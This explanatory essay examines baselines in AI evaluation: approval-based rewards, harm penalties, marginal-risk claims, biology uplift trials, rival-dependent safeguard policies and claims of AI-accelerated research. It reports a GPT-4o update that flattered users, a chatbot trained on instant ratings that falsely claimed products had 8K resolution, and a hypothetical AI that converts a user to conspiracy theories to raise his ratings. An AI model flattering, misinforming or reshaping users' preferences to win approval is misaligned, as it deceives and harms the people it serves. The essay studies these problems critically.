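The pupil's score before deployment corresponds roughly to the starting-state baseline, the score the pupil would have had without ever using the tutor to inaction, and the unaided score today to stepwise inaction. Stepwise inaction worked best as the baseline for a penalty, which encourages an agent to stay close to the baseline. But the unaided score today was the worst baseline for a reward, because rewarding an agent for beating that score encourages the agent to push it down.

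### User approval as a reward

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer left them better off than they would have been without it. A reward based on approval therefore has no baseline for measuring help. Subtracting the average rating from each rating would make training steadier but would still reward the most pleasing answers.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI changed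 several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. The test did compare the new model with an alternative, but the problem was the outcome it measured. Comparing how much users like two models can favor the more flattering one. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

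### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people to rate the help after they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the customer learned whether the product met their needs. A language model played the customers and gave the ratings. The researchers also simulated the outcomes, to avoid waiting for real ones.

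They then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots to shop for imaginary products. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products' features only from the chatbot.

| Measured among human shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
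| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

The third row uses buying nothing as its baseline, with a score of 0. Buying an unsuitable product scores -1, and buying a suitable one scores up to 1, depending on its price. People who used the first chatbot would have scored higher on average by buying nothing, yet they rated it 3.74 out of 5. The experiment is good evidence that immediate approval can reward bad advice. However, the shoppers weren't spending their own money, could ask only about the feature they needed and the price, and saw replies that the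 chatbot had generated in advance.

Collecting feedback later solves only part of the problem. Someone whose headache disappears after following a chatbot's advice may give the advice five stars, even if the headache would have gone away anyway. Liang and colleagues let people see the outcome before rating the advice, but they still have to imagine the baseline.

### When the AI can change what people want

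An AI system can also raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw some. He rates the first one −100 and each later one +100, because by then he is judging as a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps the AI ends up 100 points ahead, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will do best by converting him.

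Saying that the AI influenced Bob requires a baseline too. Carroll and his co-authors compare how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. They then examine eight ways to decide whose preferences count, including these five:

| Judge the AI's actions by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
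| Their final preferences | The AI can ignore any objections they had before it changed them |
| Their initial preferences | The AI may stop them from changing their minds |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping them develop better ones |
| All the preferences they could come to have, requiring the AI to be at least as good as inaction by each | The AI may have to do nothing |

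Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human feedback resembles the second row, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment. The third row also has a flaw, though a less obvious one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life while he is miserable.

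None of the eight works in every case, which isn't surprising, since people also disagree about when it is right to change someone's mind. A therapist's client may want their preferences to change, and a rule against influence would prevent the help they came for. The inaction baseline can still help detect influence. A developer could check whether the AI was changing users' preferences on average by comparing them with those of a holdout group.

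### Penalizing harm to individuals

A reward based on average outcomes treats a system that helps 30 people and harms none the same as one that helps 40 and harms 10. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, including some who would have recovered without it.

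| Of 100 patients | Survive | Die, and would have died untreated | Die, but would have survived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| First treatment | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Second treatment | 80 | 10 | 10 |

They define the harm of an action as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero. Here the default is no treatment, so the average harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. They then subtract a penalty from the reward:

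penalized reward = outcome - λ × harm

If survival counts as 1 and λ is 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

A harm penalty differs from a penalty for risk. Suppose Alice has invested in shares, and her AI assistant can add a guaranteed $10 to whatever they return. An assistant penalized for variable returns would rather shrink her investment, because it is penalized for the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. But with a harm penalty, the assistant never lowers her expected return, since most of her possible losses would have happened without it.

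Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. As with any estimate of individual harm, trial data alone can't confirm these figures. The model assumes, for example, that unexplained differences between patients would stay the same whatever the dose.

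Richens and colleagues also prove that any reward based only on situations, actions and outcomes would favor needless harm under some change in the environment. The proof doesn't show how often such changes happen, so a developer might still prefer a simple reward to a penalty that relies on a doubtful causal model.

A more basic objection concerns harm that would have happened anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. A simple comparison with inaction shows no harm, because the refugees would have died either way, but most people would say that the drone harmed them. The paper instead defines harm by whether an action *caused* an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes counts harmless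 actions as harmful and is impractical for models with continuous quantities such as doses. They handle the harder cases with a version of their own measure that takes into account how an outcome came about.

Both approaches still need a default, and an AI system may be able to influence it. For example, if months of advice have left someone unable to cope alone, stopping today would make them worse off, so continuing the advice looks harmless by comparison. The designer can avoid this by comparing with what would have happened if the person had never received the advice.

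People may also have good reasons to disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who dies because an AI missed a tumor that a human would probably have found. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that the AI is more accurate overall, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under the policy of using it. A developer who puts a harm penalty into training has to choose between these arguments beforehand, while a court can hear both after the death.

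## Baselines in claims about AI safety

Developers who call a model safe to release often mean that it adds little to the harm people could already do. That claim depends on a comparison, as does a claim that an AI tutor helped. But the developer is tempted to choose a strong baseline, which makes the model look harmless, rather than the weak one that would make a tutor look useful.

Suppose that 10% of people who attempt some harmful task would succeed with a new model:

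| What people would have without the new model | Succeed without it | The new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 9 points |
| The internet | 5% | 5 points |
| Rival AI models | 9% | 1 point |

All three comparisons are correct, so a critic could report that the model makes success ten times as likely, and the developer could reply that it makes almost no difference.

A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to bring the idea into the debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Some researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet.

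Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to describe the threat, the risk and defenses that exist without open models, the evidence that open models increase that risk, how easily society could respond, and the remaining uncertainties. Only one of the seven misuse studies they examined covered every step. An incomplete study can still be accurate, they point out, but it can't show whether open models increase the risk.

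"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the added risk from open models as considerable for fake sexual images. Photoshop could already produce such images, but people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the adapted models easily. The paper rates the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too.

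Findings like the second can go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't measure what open models add, but few people would now assume that they add little. The threshold OpenAI applied also has no baseline, because it describes what the model can do regardless of what other tools exist.

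*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made at release isn't enough, because users can later retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

### Trials of whether AI helps people do harm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public uplift study in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks chosen to represent skills that a misuser might need. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did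 not know who was in which group.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). On the easiest core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). People with AI also got further through the tasks, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

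Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the AI models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but gave a modest benefit. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the data are also consistent with AI more than doubling people's chances of success.

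The trial was uninformative about its main outcome because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Students without AI in Contractor and Reyes's study also overestimated its benefits.

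A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had too few participants to establish much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to two groups of five. One group had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Three people with AI finished a three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The figures after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports three successes without AI, but its description of the two attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

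Anthropic ran its own controlled trial for Claude Opus 4 to test how much AI helped people plan and acquire biological weapons, and used the trial to inform its release decision. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic released the model with stricter protections while it was still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for caution, which is better than treating an inconclusive result as reassurance.

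### Why "no significant uplift" does not mean safe

Suppose that 8 of 75 people succeed with AI and 5 of 75 without it. The ratio is 8/5 = 1.6. To find its margin of error, we work with its logarithm:

standard error of log ratio = √(1/8 - 1/75 + 1/5 - 1/75) = 0.546

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so we divide and multiply 1.6 by e^(1.96 × 0.546), or about 2.9. The interval runs from 0.55 to 4.7. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the data are compatible with AI making success almost five times as likely.

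A claim of safety needs a non-inferiority test whose margin is the most uplift the evaluator would tolerate. If that limit is a doubling, the *upper* end of the interval has to be below 2. This trial fails the test because its upper end is far above 2.

Showing that AI doesn't double the success rate takes a large trial. If 5 in 75 people succeed with or without AI, the trial needs about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. If only 1% succeed either way, it needs about 3,200 in each group. This is a problem for safety research because the tasks that matter most are those that hardly anyone can do.

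Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few or no people can complete without AI, since a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. This works if AI has a large effect, but otherwise almost everyone in both groups fails, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Measuring progress through each step helps, but someone still has to judge how much completing more steps raises the chance of eventual success.

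Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that such studies should focus on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance. Watching five people use a chatbot can show where safeguards might stop someone misusing it, but it can't support a claim that the chatbot adds little risk.

### What "internet only" means now

An internet-only control group is harder to define now that search engines show AI-written answers, because participants with an ordinary browser also have access to AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

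Blocking AI was right for estimating what AI as a whole adds, but it is less suitable for estimating what one new model adds, because people outside the trial have other models. In the table at the start of this section, the new model adds 5 points when the control group has no AI, but only 1 point when the control group has an ordinary browser and existing chatbots. A trial would need more than 13,000 people per group to detect a 1-point difference reliably, so almost any affordable trial that gave its control group existing chatbots would find no significant uplift.

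An evaluator can learn more by including two control groups, one with AI blocked and one with publicly available AI. Comparing them shows how much existing models have already added. Whatever the design, the report should specify which AI the control group could use, as the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend for other studies.

Developers often leave out details about their baselines. For example, they may report that a model scored above the human average without explaining who the humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard to fix this, developed with advice from 23 experts. The standard covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for the model itself, and the paper also offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

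For a human baseline, STREAM requires a developer to report:

- who the people were and how the evaluator recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the evaluator got them to perform at their best

A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and give another point of comparison. The standard also calls for developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which safeguards were active during the test, and what evidence would show their conclusion to be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that if publishing a detail would help someone misuse the system, the developer give it to an independent body, which can then publish a statement about it.

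Following the standard doesn't make a test good. If a developer fully described a human baseline of ten tired volunteers, the comparison would still be poor, but readers would at least know its weaknesses.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

Suppose a developer compares each new model with the one before and accepts an increase in risk of up to 20%. If six releases in a row each add 20%, they all pass, but the risk rises from 100 to 120, 144, 173, 207, 249 and then 299, about three times the original level.

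The rule is also easy to get around. A model that adds 44% would fail, but the developer could release it in two steps that each add 20%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that developers can shrink marginal risk this way, by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. It adds that if ten companies each raised the risk by 1% a month, together they would raise it by about 10% a month.

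*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a *pre-AI baseline*, such as the technology of 2023, from a *post-AI baseline*, which includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers' baselines also include competitors' models and their own previous models, so two companies' claims of low marginal risk may not be comparable.

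A limit on total risk prevents the drift. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable tolerable level of risk before assessing marginal risk. That level should be an absolute amount, because the same percentage increase does more harm when the initial risk is higher. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in both would add many more deaths from heart attacks.

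Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in one of its thresholds, which is whether a well-funded team could use a model to develop new chemical or biological weapons when it would otherwise need a rare specialist. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because the baseline is fixed, rivals can't make Anthropic's next model look safer by releasing dangerous models.

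But if Anthropic withheld one model today, the world would not return to 2023, because rivals' models would still be available. The counterfactual for one company's decision about one release therefore includes those models. A government that can restrict every developer could make all the new models unavailable, so a pre-AI baseline suits its decision much better.

The difference can be enormous. In a reply to the LessWrong post, one commenter imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The overall risk of disaster is then:

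- with three developers: (1 - 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.3%
- with two developers: (1 - 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

Each of the three developers could truthfully claim to add less than 3 percentage points of risk. None of them counts the rest of the risk, because each developer's baseline includes the other two. The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic shows why low marginal risks can't establish that the total risk is low.

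Choosing a baseline for open models takes particular care because nobody can withdraw them after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging each open release by comparing it with the developer's last one. If the earlier release was a mistake, that comparison would use it to justify the next.

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. An evaluator who relies on a fixed baseline should therefore update the defenses in it, or the estimate of marginal risk will be too high.

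### What developers do when rivals have weaker safeguards

If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, a developer has to decide whether its own safeguards are still worth keeping. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models. The table gives the relevant clauses, with Anthropic's updated to July 2026.

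| Developer | How rivals' models affect its policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Will delay highly capable models if necessary when it is clearly ahead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | May require weaker safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, under the conditions below |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | May lower security if its model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
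| Meta (February 2025) | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most explicit conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

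Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed it to lower safeguards if a rival had none. The current policy drops that clause, but it also drops the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever rivals do. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and commits to following them only in certain circumstances. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

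Meta's test is the weakest in the table. If two companies release equally dangerous models, a catastrophe could happen with only one of the models, so neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine's exposure was necessary to cause the cancer, but some courts would hold all five mines liable.

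The case for adjusting safeguards is strongest when people who would misuse a model can easily switch to another. If anyone can download an equally capable open model, blocking the same request in a closed one may make it less useful to honest users and stop few criminals. A promise that a company won't keep under competition also has little value. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about such limits is better than retaining a commitment on paper that the company won't follow in practice.

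Williams and colleagues explain why the argument often fails. A developer can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Misusers may not know about the rival's model or may find it harder to use. They may also get more from two unguarded models than from one.

The argument hardly works for accidents, because one developer's accidents don't prevent another's. Suppose an unguarded chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. A rival's unguarded chatbot with 10 million users harms 100 people. If a developer with 20 million users then drops its own safeguards, its chatbot harms another 200. Likewise, if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

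OpenAI's condition is that it stay more protective than the rival. This limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the least careful company still determines the minimum. Other industries don't usually set safety standards this way. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

I think a rival's conduct can justify relaxing a particular safeguard against misuse if the developer can show that misusers already have an equally good and convenient alternative. It is a poor reason to relax protections against accidents or loss of control. Developers should also publish their estimate of total risk alongside their estimate of marginal risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's new risk reports as meant to do this, even for models that add little to the danger from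 others. GovAI worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

### Claims that AI is speeding up AI research

Developers also assess whether AI is speeding up AI research, because rapid progress could outpace safety work. The baseline is the speed of progress without AI's help, and different estimates of that speed can lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI helped.

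Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year. Easy ideas have since run out, so researchers would now manage only 4 units a year without AI's help, but with it they still manage 10. AI research is then no faster than it was in the past, but it is 2.5 times as fast as in the counterfactual without AI's help.

Anthropic's threshold uses past progress as its baseline. The rate of progress must double relative to both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

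The company uses this baseline because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just continue. This is sensible, and the baseline also can't drift upward as AI contributes more. But in the example, if the slowdown in human ideas ended while AI kept its 2.5-fold effect, progress would jump from 10 units to 25. An evaluator who tracked only the total would get no warning, so Anthropic should also estimate the counterfactual.

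Doubling the rate of progress also differs from doubling what researchers produce. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Researchers who work twice as fast may not achieve this, since they still must wait for computers to run their experiments.

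The staff survey behind Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure doesn't show that progress was four times as fast. If progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, for instance, it would only have been twice as fast. The survey also has all the problems of self-report. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic used the past rate of improvement as its baseline, which is closer to what the threshold requires. But the estimate's range includes both a slight acceleration and one well above the threshold.

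Google DeepMind has made seemingly conflicting statements about how much AI contributes to its progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

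Both statements could be true. A steady index shows that progress was no faster than before, while a "major factor" is something without which the gains would have been smaller. But the October report attributed the one model that scored above the trend to more computing power and organizational investment, so the difference in baselines may not fully explain why the statements differ. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no estimate of what the lab would have achieved without AI, and the index can't be used to make one. DeepMind could start to find out by randomly assigning some research projects to go without AI for a few weeks, if its researchers would agree.
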